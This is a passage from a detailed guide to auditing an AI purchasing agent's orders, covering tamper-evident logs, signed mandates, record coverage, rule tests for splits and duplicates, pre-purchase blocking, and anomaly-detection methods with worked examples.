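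For the manufacturer's 12,000 orders, each proof would need 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Srivastava's prototype built a tree of 50,000 events in 47 milliseconds, with proofs of 512 bytes. The computation required is therefore unlikely to deter a company, but the tests measured speed and size and did not involve a real dispute.

Copying the last hash creates a small weakness, because a log of three records has the same root as a log that lists the third record twice. The company should therefore also tell the witness how many records there are. In Srivastava's design, the published entry contains the root, a batch number, the publisher's identity and the time, but not the number of records.

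| Change | Chain or tree alone | With an outside witness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the cartridge price and leaves the hashes as they were | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Someone deletes the gloves and leaves the hashes as they were | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Someone changes a price and recalculates every hash | Misses it | Reveals it |
| Someone removes the seals and replaces the log with a valid shorter one | Misses it | Reveals it |
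| The software records a false price at the start | Misses it | Misses it |
| The software never records a fourth purchase | Misses it | Misses it |

The witness can reveal only changes made after it receives the hash. If the company sends one hash each evening, an operator can alter a morning order before then without being detected. Srivastava's default interval is 60 seconds.

A false entry passes every hash check because a hash shows only that the text hasn't changed since the software hashed it. Suppose the log records supplier B's price for the cartridges as $29 when B quoted $25. The hash of the false price is valid, and supplier A looks like the cheapest choice. To find the error, the auditor needs B's original quotation.

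Special hardware can narrow this gap by certifying which program produced a record, so nobody can pass off a record from other software. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that this does not prove the program behaved correctly. It would not help if the program misread B's price.

### Signed mandates as evidence of authority

An unaltered log may still be weak evidence that the owner authorised a purchase. An entry that reads "mandate version 7" is the company's own claim, and a supplier or bank may not accept it. A digital signature is stronger evidence. The signer's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the document, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the code and that nobody has changed the document since.

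With Google's AP2, the auditor of the concert-ticket purchase can check the user's signature on the open mandate and confirm that the mandate was in force when the agent bought the tickets. The manufacturer could do something similar by having its purchasing manager sign each version of the agent's mandate.

A valid signature does not prove that the user understood the document. If the user meant to allow $1,000 but typed $10,000, the signature is still valid. A thief who has the user's phone and can pass its security check can also produce a valid signature. Purchases that the agent makes outside AP2 leave no signed mandate, so an auditor who has every valid mandate may still be missing purchases.

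Competing schemes leave different evidence. Under American Express's Intent Intelligence framework, the company that receives the approved instruction also decides whether to pay a customer's claim, so the customer's own copy matters in a dispute. Srivastava describes another rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, as rules for managing mandates and limiting what agents can do. He argues that neither ACP nor AP2 gives companies a common record format or a reliable order of events. His account of the protocols needs some caution because he credits AP2 to a group of researchers and does not mention Google.

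In Srivastava's example, a retailer's agent pays a supplier $500,000. Two days later, the supplier claims the transaction was unauthorised, while the retailer insists the agent stayed within its mandate. Each has its own logs, and a regulator cannot tell whether either side has changed them. Srivastava claims witnessed logs would resolve the dispute. They would show whether anyone had altered a record after publication, but the regulator would need the signed mandate to establish what the retailer had authorised. If either side had recorded a false message at the start, the witnessed log would preserve it.

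### Unaltered records that leave something out

Suppose a supplier search returns 40 offers, but the logging software stores only the first 20. The software hashes those 20 and sends the hash to a witness, and every later check passes. If the cheapest offer was number 31, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the agent had found the best price.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore separate integrity, which concerns whether someone could have altered a record, from coverage, which concerns how much of the event the record includes. They cite measurements from a system that had observed 3,413 public web addresses 4,734 times. The operator had to exclude 82 addresses (2.4%) because the system might have read only part of their content. For 74 of them, the system had stored exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit for one address. The other eight were compressed files that the system had cut off at the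 limit and that grew beyond it when unpacked. In each case, the hash would still have matched what the system had stored.

Auditors should not rely on a file's length to detect changes. In another measurement, 294 of the 298 pages whose hash changed between observations kept exactly the same length, so a check of length alone would have missed them. It would also miss a change from $780 to $680 in a purchase log.

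Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a US company that provides verification services, published the figures in October 2026 in response to the September version of Ghanem and Al-Bander's paper, and the revised version includes them. Certisyn was measuring its own system, and web pages differ from purchase logs, so it can't be assumed that 2.4% of purchase records are incomplete. Certisyn also has a commercial interest, since it filed a licence statement with the internet standards body IETF for Hillier's proposed method of reporting coverage (Certisyn, 2026). But the problem does not depend on Certisyn's figures, because any logging software with a size limit can cut off a long record.

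An auditor can check for truncated decision traces by sorting the traces by size. If many of the largest are exactly the same size, the software is probably cutting them off. The auditor can also compare the number of offers in a trace with the number the supplier system reports sending.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every record supporting an audit conclusion state whether the software finished reading, what group of items the record came from, and what was excluded and why. *The Coverage Attestation Profile (CAP-1)* (Hillier, 2026) applies a similar idea to the whole examination. The examiner must list every unexamined item and choose a reason from a fixed set, such as a software failure or a deliberate exclusion. An examination with failed items cannot count as complete. According to Hillier, security scans for the payment card industry have followed a similar rule since 2006.

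If 300 of the manufacturer's 12,000 traces had reached the size limit, the auditor would list those 300 and apply any conclusion about rejected offers only to the other 11,700. Hillier also asks examiners to state where their total came from. A total of 12,000 from the agent's own log is weaker than one based on bank and supplier records, because the log omits the two unlogged purchases. Hillier acknowledges that a report can follow all his rules and still be entirely false, so the auditor has to check some of the listed items against their sources.

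### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to log events automatically, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that Article 12 does not require those logs to be tamper-evident. Under Articles 19 and 26 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The organisation using the system must also monitor how it works.

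These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in June 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

Even then, an agent that buys filter cartridges will probably fall outside them. Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but not the purchase of ordinary goods. An agent that chose between individual freelance workers might count as a recruitment system, so the company should recheck the classification before giving its agent a new kind of task.

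Most companies will therefore have to choose their own retention period for decision traces, while following tax and accounting law for invoices. Six months may be too short, because an order from the first day of the quarter is 121 days old when the manufacturer's quarterly report comes out. That would leave about two months to investigate it. The company should keep the traces at least until its longest deadline for disputing a payment or making a contract claim has passed.

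Keeping everything indefinitely also creates a privacy risk, because traces can contain personal data. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend tamper-evident storage only for the records that support an audit's conclusions. With a design like Srivastava's, which stores the full details separately, the company can delete those details when the retention period ends and keep the short records. The auditor can still verify the rest of the log but can no longer see the deleted details.

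## Testing every purchase against written rules

Once the auditor has a complete log, a program can compare each of the manufacturer's 12,000 orders with the written rules. Where an order and a rule disagree, the program flags a possible compliance gap, and the auditor confirms or dismisses it. Eight tests cover most of the ground:

| Test | Records needed | Flags an order when | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
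|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Order total, limit on that date, approvals | The total exceeds the limit and nobody approved it | An approval that sits in another system | A total that omits delivery charges |
| Approved supplier | Supplier's identity, dated list | The supplier was not on the list that day | An approved supplier that changed its name | A removed supplier selling through an approved marketplace |
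| Expired mandate | Order time, mandate's dates | The order falls outside those dates | Clocks in different time zones | A subscription that renews after the mandate ends |
| Split orders | Supplier, category, amount, date | Orders close together exceed the limit in total | Regular orders for separate needs | Parts bought from two suppliers |
| Duplicate payment | Payee, amount, date | Two payments match, exactly or nearly | A weekly order for the same goods | A repeat several weeks later |
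| Three-way match | Order, goods-received note, invoice | Quantities or prices differ | A delivery in two instalments | Goods that nobody needed |
| Contract price | Contract price list, price paid | The price is above the contract price | A surcharge that the contract allows | The same product bought outside the contract |
| Separate approval | Identities of buyer and approver | The same person or system did both | Two people who share a login | An approver who never reads the orders |

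Government auditors have run many of these tests on purchases that employees make with official payment cards. An agent may make different mistakes from an employee, but the records and rules are similar, so the results are a useful guide to how well the tests work.

### Limits, documents and approvals

The spending-limit test must use the limit that applied on the day of the order. In March 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) doubled its limit for small purchases from $10,000 to $20,000 because of the pandemic. *Fiscal Year 2020 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (VA Office of Inspector General, 2021) applied the old limit to purchases up to 14 March and the new one from 15 March. A program using only the new limit would have passed a $15,000 purchase made in February without the extra checks that purchase needed.

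The limit can also depend on the type of purchase. VA OIG's *Alleged Split Purchases at the VA St. Louis Health Care System* examined 268 purchases from one vendor and found that 211 exceeded the $2,000 limit for construction work and 178 were split purchases. Because 154 purchases broke both rules, the correct total was 235 rather than 389. An auditor who runs several tests should likewise count each faulty order once.

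The expiry test can catch violations that look like routine purchases. VA OIG's *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards* (2017) found that buyers in one VA region followed the rules while a contract for restroom supplies was active. After it expired, they made 18 split purchases from the same vendor, worth about $73,000. An AI agent could similarly keep ordering from a familiar supplier after its authority to do so has ended.

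A three-way match compares what the agent ordered, what the warehouse received and what the supplier invoiced. Suppose the agent orders 30 cartridges at $26 each, the warehouse counts 28 and the supplier invoices for 30. The company should pay $728 for the 28 cartridges it received and query the other $52. According to VA OIG's *Financial Efficiency Inspection of the VA Tampa Healthcare System* (2025), VA policy requires a related monthly check, in which finance offices confirm that the balances of open orders agree with documents such as purchase orders, receiving reports and invoices.

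A three-way match does not show whether the company needed the goods or whether the agent was allowed to buy them. If the manufacturer's suppliers delivered and invoiced exactly what the agent ordered, all 24 faulty orders would pass.

The contract-price test covers only purchases that the program can link to a contract. VA OIG (2026) found that the VA's National Acquisition Center had not reviewed $197.4 million of purchases outside the department's main supply contract. The VA therefore could not identify inappropriate purchases among them or save money by moving them onto the contract. The auditor should also list every off-contract order for a product that a contract covers and compare the price paid with the contract price.

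Separating ordering from approval prevents a buyer from authorising its own purchases. *VHA Purchase Cards*, by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), lists inadequate separation among the weaknesses that led to improper purchases at the VA's health service. The service did require the people who authorised purchases to be different from those who made and recorded them, according to Government Executive's *GAO issues recommendations for improving purchase card program* (2004).

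The approval record for an agent's purchase has to identify the person who approved it. Koch and Wellbrock describe a purchasing agent that pauses for approval but logs the approval without linking it to whoever gave it. The order may be fine, but the auditor cannot show that anyone other than the agent approved it.

The approver named in a record may not have looked closely at the purchase. The VA lets most approvers oversee no more than 25 card accounts. VA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024) found 26 approvers over that limit, who together oversaw about 240,800 purchases in a year, or roughly 9,300 each. All of those purchases could pass a test that only checks whether the buyer and approver are different people.

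### An agent with an out-of-date supplier record

Koch and Wellbrock also describe an agent that reads an out-of-date supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to an unapproved supplier. The task appears complete. They attribute the fault to a missing link between the approved-supplier check and the moment the order goes out.

The manufacturer's six orders to a removed supplier could have resulted from an outdated copy of the supplier list. Suppose the agent saved a copy on 1 May, and the company removed the supplier on 14 May. On 20 May, the agent finds the supplier in its copy and places an order. The policy check reads the same copy, so it logs "approved supplier: passed".

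An audit test that relies on that log entry, or on the agent's copy of the list, will repeat the mistake and pass the order. The auditor needs a separate list, kept by the purchasing department, that records the date and time of every addition and removal and that the agent cannot edit. For each order, the program checks whether the supplier was on that list when the order was placed. It should identify suppliers by a tax number or similar code, because companies change their names and some have similar names.

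With such a list, the test flags all six orders and nothing else. But the test depends on the list's dates being accurate. If the purchasing manager decided to drop the supplier on 14 May and a clerk did not update the list until 21 May, the order from 20 May would pass. The auditor can check for such delays by comparing the dates of a few removals with the emails or minutes that record the decisions.

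### Split orders

To find split orders, the program adds up orders that may belong together and compares the total with the approval limit:

- It takes the orders that went through without approval and groups them by supplier and product category.
- For each order, it adds the amounts of all orders in the same group on that day and the preceding days in the window.
- If the total exceeds $5,000, it flags every order in the total.

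For a window of *w* days ending on day *d*, the total is the sum of the group's orders from day *d* − *w* + 1 to day *d*. A 1-day window covers only day *d*, while a 7-day window also covers the six days before it.

The manufacturer's eight split orders came from four purchases:

| Purchase | Orders | Highest 1-day total | Highest 7-day total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine part | $4,500 and $4,500 on 8 April | $9,000 | $9,000 |
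| Hydraulic hose | $4,200 on 6 May, $4,100 on 9 May | $4,200 | $8,300 |
| Steel bar | $4,800 on 2 June, $3,900 on 7 June | $4,800 | $8,700 |
| Conveyor parts | $3,700 of belts and $3,600 of rollers on 17 June | $3,700 | $3,700 |

The 1-day window catches only the two orders for the machine part, out of eight orders in all. The 7-day window also catches the hose and steel orders, for a total of six. Both windows miss the conveyor parts because belts and rollers belong to different categories.

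Employees have split purchases in the same way. The Washington Examiner's *South Carolina Veterans Affairs employees misused government purchasing cards, IG finds* describes a $5,483 order for sets of locks and keys that was split into $2,800 for keys and $2,683 for locks. The two orders went to the same vendor seven minutes apart. Grouping by supplier alone would catch both this case and the conveyor parts, but it would also raise more false alarms for suppliers that sell many kinds of goods.

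A longer window also causes more false alarms. If the factory uses 30 cartridges a day and the agent orders them daily from supplier A, each order costs $780 and seven orders cost $5,460. The 7-day window flags them all, even though each order meets a separate need. In the example, the 1-day window flags 20 orders, two of them faulty, and the 7-day window flags 120, six of them faulty. Precision, the share of flagged orders that are faulty, falls from 10% to 5%. A 7-day window also still misses a second order placed on the eighth day.

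VA OIG applied a same-day test to purchases from the year to June 2023 and found 12,144 potential splits, covering more than 47,000 purchases worth over $188 million. The test grouped purchases by date, buyer and card but not by supplier, so several unrelated purchases by one buyer could be flagged as a split. The team did not check individual cases, so the number of actual splits is unknown.

Grouping by buyer also misses a purchase split among several people. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes staff in the same office of the US Department of the Interior who bought from the same vendor on the same day, each with their own card. A company that runs several purchasing agents should therefore combine all their orders before applying the test.

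The VA's definition of a split purchase requires that the buyer intended to avoid the limit, which a list of amounts and dates cannot establish. With an agent, the auditor can more simply check whether one request led to several orders. If the decision trace shows a single request for a $9,000 part followed by two orders for $4,500 each, the agent made two purchases when the company needed only one.

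A company can also remove intent from the rule, as the five-day rule for office supplies does. The test then gives a definite answer. But some regular purchases, such as daily deliveries, would also need approval, so the company would have to approve them in advance.

Palm Beach County OIG's *Splitting Purchases* (2025) also lists similar purchases from one supplier, each just under an approval limit, as a warning sign. An order for $4,900 breaks no rule, so this sign is more useful in a statistical search for unusual purchases than as a rule test.

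### Duplicate payments

Exact matching flags two payments if the payee, amount and date are all the same. Approximate matching allows small differences, which the auditor sets in advance. For the manufacturer, the program uses these tolerances:

- The payees' names differ by at most one letter after the program removes punctuation and endings such as "Ltd".
- The amounts differ by at most 1%.
- The dates are no more than seven days apart.

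One of the manufacturer's duplicates looks like this:

| Field | First order | Second order | Exact match? | Approximate match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Halden Seals Ltd | Halden Seal Limited | No | Yes, one letter differs |
| Amount | $1,240.00 | $1,246.20 | No | Yes, 0.5% apart |
| Date | 6 May | 9 May | No | Yes, three days apart |

An agent could create such a pair by retrying an order that the supplier's system had accepted but failed to confirm.

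Exact matching finds none of the ten duplicates, while approximate matching finds eight. The two it misses are an order the agent placed 16 days after the original and one whose invoice was 3% higher because of a delivery charge. Tolerances of 30 days and 5% would catch both, but they would also flag many legitimate monthly orders.

Even exact matching can flag an unmanageable number of purchases. VA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2019 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2020) looked for purchases with the same date, merchant, card and amount, and flagged 1,805,860 of 7,168,677, or 25.2%. It is unlikely that a quarter of the VA's purchases involved a double payment, since hospitals buy many identical items and two equal charges on one day may be separate purchases. VA OIG did not check individual cases. Its scale counted anything above 20% as high risk, but it rated the programme medium risk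 after considering other evidence. Its reports for 2020 and 2023 do not test for duplicates.

Results for the manufacturer's 18 split and duplicate orders depend heavily on the settings:

| Test | Orders flagged | Faulty orders caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split orders, 1-day window | 20 | 2 of 8 | 10% |
| Split orders, 7-day window | 120 | 6 of 8 | 5% |
| Duplicates, exact matching | 15 | 0 of 10 | 0% |
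| Duplicates, approximate matching | 200 | 8 of 10 | 4% |

The stricter settings catch two of the 18 orders, and the looser ones catch 14. If the two looser tests never flag the same order, someone has to review 320 orders to find those 14.

Request numbers can shorten the work. Two orders with the same request number are probably a duplicate or a split, while the weekly glove order has a new number each time. This check misses the duplicate if the agent received the same request twice and logged it under two numbers.

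The request can also show which fault occurred. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes a VA employee who bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900 and, 22 minutes later, bought another 16 from the same vendor for the same price. A duplicate test would flag the pair, but the auditors classed it as a split purchase. The request could show whether the hospital needed 32 cables and the buyer split the order to avoid a limit, or whether it needed only 16 and the second order was a duplicate.

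### How many flags turn out to be violations

The manufacturer's tests catch 20 of the 24 faulty orders, including the six to a removed supplier. They flag 326 orders, so about 6% of the flags are correct.

In a joint review by inspectors general at 20 US agencies, rules flagged more than 560,000 of 1.8 million real purchases, according to FEDweek's *IG Council Calls for Tighter Controls Over Purchase Cards*. The auditors then drew a sample from the quarter of those flags they considered riskiest. The inspectors' own report, CIGIE's *Purchase Card Initiative* (2018), puts the sample at 1,255 purchases worth about $1.3 million. The auditors found that 501 of these, or 40%, did not comply with the rules, but found no evidence of fraud.

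USPS OIG's *U.S. Postal Service’s High-Risk Purchase Card Transactions* (2017), the Postal Service's part of the review, applied seven criteria, including spending limits, split purchases and weekend purchases, and flagged 102,191 of 325,999 purchases. The auditors then examined 100 high-risk purchases and found that 19 broke the rules. Fifteen had no purchase request in the ordering system, and four lacked receipts or other records. None of the seven criteria tested for either fault, so the auditors found them only by reading the files. A program could easily check every order from a purchasing agent for a request number and an invoice.

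The auditors sampled only the riskiest flags, so neither the 40% nor the 19% is the precision of the rules as a whole. They also did not sample purchases that no rule had flagged, so the figures don't measure how many faults the rules missed.

Some false alarms come from wrong data. For fiscal year 2020, VA OIG found $19.2 million of sales tax recorded on 436,590 purchases, although the federal government is generally exempt. A VA official said that some vendors report tax that nobody paid, because Visa charges them lower fees for supplying more data. Without the receipts, the VA could not tell which tax had been paid. An auditor should check a new test's flags against original documents before reporting a total.

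### What written rules cannot settle

If the records are accurate, a program can check whether an order exceeded $5,000 or whether its supplier was on the list that day, and it will give the same answer each time. It can't check in the same way whether the agent followed a policy of treating suppliers "fairly". Koch and Wellbrock treat fairness in supplier ranking as a matter for human judgement, and say periodic audits can support that judgement.

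Precise rules can also conflict. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven rules for a system of AI agents that orders supermarket stock. One forbids any purchase order without explicit human confirmation. Another requires human approval for orders above $10,000, which suggests that smaller orders do not need it. A $2,000 order that nobody confirmed breaks the first rule but not the second. The company has to decide which rule applies before an auditor can test such an order.

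If a pump fails at night and no approved supplier has a replacement, buying from another supplier may be the right decision even though it breaks the rule. The company can allow an emergency exception that requires a named approver and a reason. A program can then check that both are present, but a person has to judge whether there was an emergency. If exceptions become common, the auditor should ask whether the approved list is too short or whether staff are using emergencies to get around it.

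Rules also miss faults nobody anticipated, such as the one-hour flight connection. A rule the auditor adds afterwards helps only with later purchases of the same kind.

Finally, an order can comply with every rule and still be poor value. At the VA, GAO reported improper purchases, which broke the rules, separately from more than $300,000 of wasteful ones, which included purchases that cost too much. None of the eight tests checks for waste such as the manufacturer's overpayments to the first supplier listed.

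### Blocking violations before purchase

If a program can recognise a violation from the order itself, the company should use it to stop the order. An audit can find the manufacturer's six orders to a removed supplier only after they were sent. Checking each order against the current supplier list just before sending it would have stopped all six.

Koch and Wellbrock suggest three questions for deciding which rules can work this way. Can the software see the relevant facts before the action? Is the rule clear enough for a program to apply? Is there time to intervene without defeating the purpose of the task? If any answer is no, but the records would later show whether the agent kept to the rule, they leave it to an audit. On this basis, the manufacturer could divide its tests as follows:

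| Fault | Earliest point to stop it | Left for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier not approved | Before the order | Whether the list was up to date |
| Order above the limit | Before the order, until a person approves it | Whether the approver had the authority |
| Split purchase | When the second order takes the total over the limit | Splits across categories, suppliers or longer periods |
| Duplicate | Before the second order or payment | Repeats outside the tolerances |
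| Invoice that does not match the delivery | Before payment | Goods that match but that nobody needed |
| Preference for the first supplier | Cannot be seen in one order | All of it |

Blocking works less well for splits because the first order looks normal. With a 7-day total, the program could hold the second order for the machine part, the hose and the steel, but not the first. It would also hold the daily cartridge order once the week's total passed $5,000, and the factory might run out of filters while it waited for approval.

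Some designs have the agent check the rules itself. In the system that Bandara and colleagues tested, the agent reads the rules before each action and then proceeds, changes its plan or refers the decision to a person. In one case it stopped before placing a $45,000 order, which a manager then reviewed and approved. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may reach different conclusions about the same rule on different runs, and that hostile text can manipulate it. Their test covered only four scenarios, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it fails. For clear rules such as a spending limit, ordinary software outside the agent is safer, because it applies the rule the same way each time and does not read the supplier's messages.

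A block can also stop purchases that the company needs. Koch and Wellbrock give the example of a rule that blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, even for a legitimate emergency purchase that should have gone through an exception process. Refused orders don't appear in the purchase log, so an auditor who reads only that log would conclude that the rule had worked perfectly. The company should keep a record of every refused order and the reason for it, and the auditor should ask the people who made those requests what happened next. If blocking an order for a pump stopped a production line, the rule may have cost the company more than the violation it was meant to prevent.

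## Finding purchases that look unusual

Anomaly detection can find faults that written rules miss because no one thought of them in advance. A program uses past purchases to estimate what is normal for the agent, scores each new purchase by how far it departs from that, and flags the highest-scoring purchases for someone to check.

### Building a baseline

To set up a detector for the manufacturer, the auditor would:

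- Choose the past purchases that will serve as the baseline, such as those of the previous four quarters, and remove any known to be faulty.
- Describe each purchase with a few numbers, such as the price per unit, the quantity and the days since the last order for the same product.
- Group the purchases that it makes sense to compare. An order for $310 is normal for gloves and strange for a pump.
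- Score each new purchase against its group.
- Set a threshold and send every purchase above it to a reviewer.

Many suppliers have too little payment history for this kind of check. In *The Payment Heterogeneity Index*, Christodoulides (2026) analysed 38,966 payments that the City of York Council in England made between May and October 2025. After he merged different spellings of the same name, 1,896 suppliers remained, but only 119 had received the 50 payments his method required. Those 119 accounted for about 70% of the payments he analysed. The other suppliers need a different kind of check, such as comparing their prices with those of similar suppliers.

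A baseline also goes out of date. When the agent's model version changes, the old purchases show how a different model bought. The auditor should start a new baseline but keep the old one for comparison. Otherwise, the auditor would count any fault that came with the new model as normal from the first day.

### Scoring a single purchase

#### Robust z-score

A z-score measures how far a value lies from the average of its group, in units of the group's usual spread. The ordinary version works badly when the group contains an extreme value, because that value raises both the average and the spread. A robust z-score uses medians, which a single extreme value barely moves:

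*z* = (*x* − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here *x* is the value to score. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the group's values and their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable with an ordinary z-score when the values follow a bell curve. A common threshold is 3.5.

Suppose seven orders for filter cartridges have unit prices of $24, $25, $25, $26, $27, $27 and $40. The median is $26, and the distances from it are $2, $1, $1, $0, $1, $1 and $14, so the MAD is $1. The $40 order scores 14 / 1.4826, or 9.4, far above the threshold. Its ordinary z-score is only 2.2, because the order pulls the average up to $27.71 and the standard deviation up to $5.53.

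An order at $26 scores exactly 0. That was the price the agent paid supplier A while supplier B was asking $25.

If more than half of a group's prices are identical, the MAD is zero and the formula fails, so the program needs a minimum spread, such as 1% of the median. Christodoulides divides by a different robust measure, the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values.

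#### Isolation forest

An isolation forest combines several features of a purchase, while a z-score uses one number at a time. The program takes a random sample of purchases, picks one feature at random, such as the price, and splits the sample at a random value between the lowest and the highest. It keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way until each purchase is alone or the tree of splits reaches a set depth. A few splits usually separate a $7,500 pump from orders of around $750, while an ordinary glove order takes many to separate from the rest.

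The program repeats this for hundreds of samples and averages the number of splits. *Semi-Supervised Supply Chain Fraud Detection with Unsupervised Pre-Filtering* (2025) gives the score as:

*s* = 2^(−*E* / *c*), where *c* = 2*H* − 2(*n* − 1) / *n*

*E* is the purchase's average number of splits, *n* is the number of purchases in each sample, and *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/(*n* − 1). *c* is the expected number of splits, which is about 10.25 for samples of 256 purchases. A purchase that needs four splits scores 0.76, one that needs the expected number scores 0.50, and one that needs twelve scores 0.44.

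#### Autoencoder reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Training on past purchases adjusts the network until it rebuilds typical ones well. As *Ensemble of Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees with Autoencoders* (2025) explains, it rebuilds abnormal records less accurately, so the size of the error can serve as the anomaly score:

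error = (*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + …

The *x* values describe the purchase and the *y* values are the network's reconstruction. Suppose that quantity and total price, both scaled from 0 to 1, normally rise together. The network might reconstruct an order with 0.8 for both as 0.79 and 0.81, for an error of 0.0002. It might reconstruct an order with a quantity of 0.2 and a price of 0.8 as 0.5 and 0.5, for an error of 0.18. A z-score on each value would miss the second order because neither value is unusual alone.

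### Detecting slow change

An agent may shift its orders towards one supplier so gradually that no single week looks odd. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small deviations until they become noticeable:

*S*(*t*) = the larger of 0 and *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *m* − *k*

Here *x*(*t*) is this week's value, *m* is the normal value and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when the running total *S* passes a limit *h*.

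Suppose the manufacturer's agent places 100 filter orders a week and supplier A normally receives 30% of them. The auditor sets the allowance at 2 percentage points and the limit at 20. Each week, the program subtracts 32 from A's share and adds the result to the total, which never falls below zero:

| Week | A's share of orders | Share minus 32 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | −3 | 0 |
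| 2 | 33% | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 30% | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 34% | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 33% | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 35% | +3 | 6 |
| 7 | 36% | +4 | 10 |
| 8 | 35% | +3 | 13 |
| 9 | 37% | +5 | 18 |
| 10 | 38% | +6 | 24: alarm |

Testing each week separately would have found nothing. With 100 orders a week, A's share varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so a test set at three standard deviations would not flag a week until the share reached 44%.

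With these settings and an accurate baseline, the chart would give a false alarm by chance about once every six years. A company that ran 50 such charts would get one about every six weeks. An alarm that reflects a real change may also have an innocent cause, such as a price cut by supplier A.

The normal value *m* has to stay fixed. If the program recalculated it each week from the previous four weeks, *m* would rise along with A's share. In week 10, *m* would be 35.75%, and A's share of 38% would exceed it by only 2.25 points.

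### When Benford's law applies

In many collections of amounts, low first digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of amounts that begin with the digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30.1% for 1, 9.7% for 4 and 4.6% for 9. Auditors compare the actual shares with these because invented or manipulated amounts often deviate from them.

The law suits large, mixed collections of amounts that range from a few dollars to many thousands and result from many different prices and quantities. It does not suit:

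- amounts within a narrow range, such as $400 to $900, where none can begin with 1
- repeated fixed prices, such as a weekly glove order for $310
- data with a cut-off, such as a list of payments over $250
- assigned numbers, such as invoice numbers
- small groups, because among 100 orders fewer than five should begin with 9

Even where Benford's law applies, it would not help much with the manufacturer's faults. Among 12,000 orders, it predicts 1,163 that begin with 4, and chance typically moves that number by about 32. Five of the eight split orders begin with 4, too few to stand out from this variation. If the agent had placed 150 extra orders just under the $5,000 limit, the test would probably have revealed them.

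The test would not detect an agent that overpays by the same percentage on every purchase, whatever the percentage, because multiplying every amount by the same factor leaves a Benford pattern unchanged. More broadly, Christodoulides notes that first digits may not capture all the patterns that deserve review.

### Why most flags are wrong

Faults are rare, so even a small false alarm rate can produce far more wrong flags than right ones. A detector might catch 80% of faulty orders and wrongly flag 2% of sound ones. Of the manufacturer's 12,000 orders, 24 are violations. The other 11,976 count as sound here, including the 3,000 overpriced ones, because they broke no rule.

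- The detector flags 80% of the 24 faulty orders, or about 19.
- It also flags 2% of the 11,976 sound orders, or about 240.
- Of the 259 flags in total, 19 are right, for a precision of about 7%.

In general, if *p* is the share of orders that are faulty, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
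|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 19 | 240 | 7% |
| 100% | 2% | 24 | 240 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 19 | 24 | 44% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 12 | 24 | 33% |

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2% would raise precision to 44%, while a perfect detection rate would barely improve it. The lower false alarm rate would also reduce the reviewers' work from 65 hours to 11, at 15 minutes per flag.

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but this also lets more faults through. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, measured this trade-off on artificial AI-agent payments modelled on totals from a real payment service. Their detectors caught 26% of the attacks when allowed to flag up to 1% of honest traffic, and 69% when allowed to flag up to 20%.

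Another option is to review only the orders that both a rule test and an anomaly detector flag. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, set out to test this combination. The manufacturer's rule tests caught 20 of the 24 faulty orders and wrongly flagged 306 sound ones. If the detector's errors were independent of the rules' errors, the two together would flag about 16 faulty orders and six sound ones. In practice, the errors would overlap. For example, both could flag a large legitimate order close to the limit.

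The reviews are worth their cost only if the purchases are large enough. Srivastava and Paul assume that a review costs $1, which is 143 times the median payment of $0.007 in their data. They put the break-even point near a median payment of $0.05. A company whose orders average $750, as the manufacturer's do, can easily afford to check them individually. If an agent buys data for fractions of a cent, someone should instead review the agent as a whole once enough suspicious payments have accumulated.

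### Results on real records

Researchers rarely know which real purchases were faulty, so most of them plant faults in the data and count how many a detector finds. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, did this with the accounting ledgers of four real companies. They altered 1.5% of the entries, for instance by inserting an extreme amount or an account the company had never used. They ranked all entries with nine detectors and counted the planted faults among the top 100, as if an auditor had time to read only those. One detector was a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an entry by its distance from the fifth most similar one.

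| Entries in ledger | Planted faults | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,461 | 52 | 4 | 38 | 40 |
| 5,080 | 76 | 3 | 22 | 29 |
| 17,505 | 263 | 4 | 23 | 42 |
| 279,975 | 4,200 | 11 | 98 | 34 |

A random selection of 100 entries would contain 1.5 planted faults on average, so the isolation forest did little better than chance on the three smaller ledgers. Two detectors that treat each field separately, much as a z-score does, never found more than eight faults.

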